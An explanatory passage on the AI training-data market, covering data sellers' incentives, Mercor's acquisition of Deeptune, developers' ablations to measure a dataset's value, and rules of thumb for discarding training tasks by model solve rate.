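Companies that sell data benefit when developers think they need more of it. When Mercor's chief executive announced its new funding, he argued that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor would profit if that were true, and it has been expanding what it sells. According to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that designs training environments and that Foody had personally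 backed. The experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, which showed steady gains from more examples, also came from a data seller, Scale AI, but the Allen Institute for AI, which doesn't depend on selling data, found similar gains.

Foody's pitch to ordinary businesses is closer to LIMA's thesis. He tells them they can start from a capable open model and post-train it with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". That claim is reasonable when the company has a narrow task, and it suggests that even someone who sells data doesn't think everyone needs as much of it as a frontier developer does.

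Sellers can't keep customers for long if those customers check the data and find it doesn't help. 硅星人 reports that developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy. They run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset and comparing the results, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be messy. Some also produce more of their own data, to avoid paying a supplier's margin and to keep their priorities secret.

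Developers also discard tasks that were good when they bought them. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since a task it never solves may be impossible. One interviewee suggested keeping a few unsolved tasks for later and dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Meta similarly discarded millions of third-party demonstrations when it developed Llama 2 in 2023.
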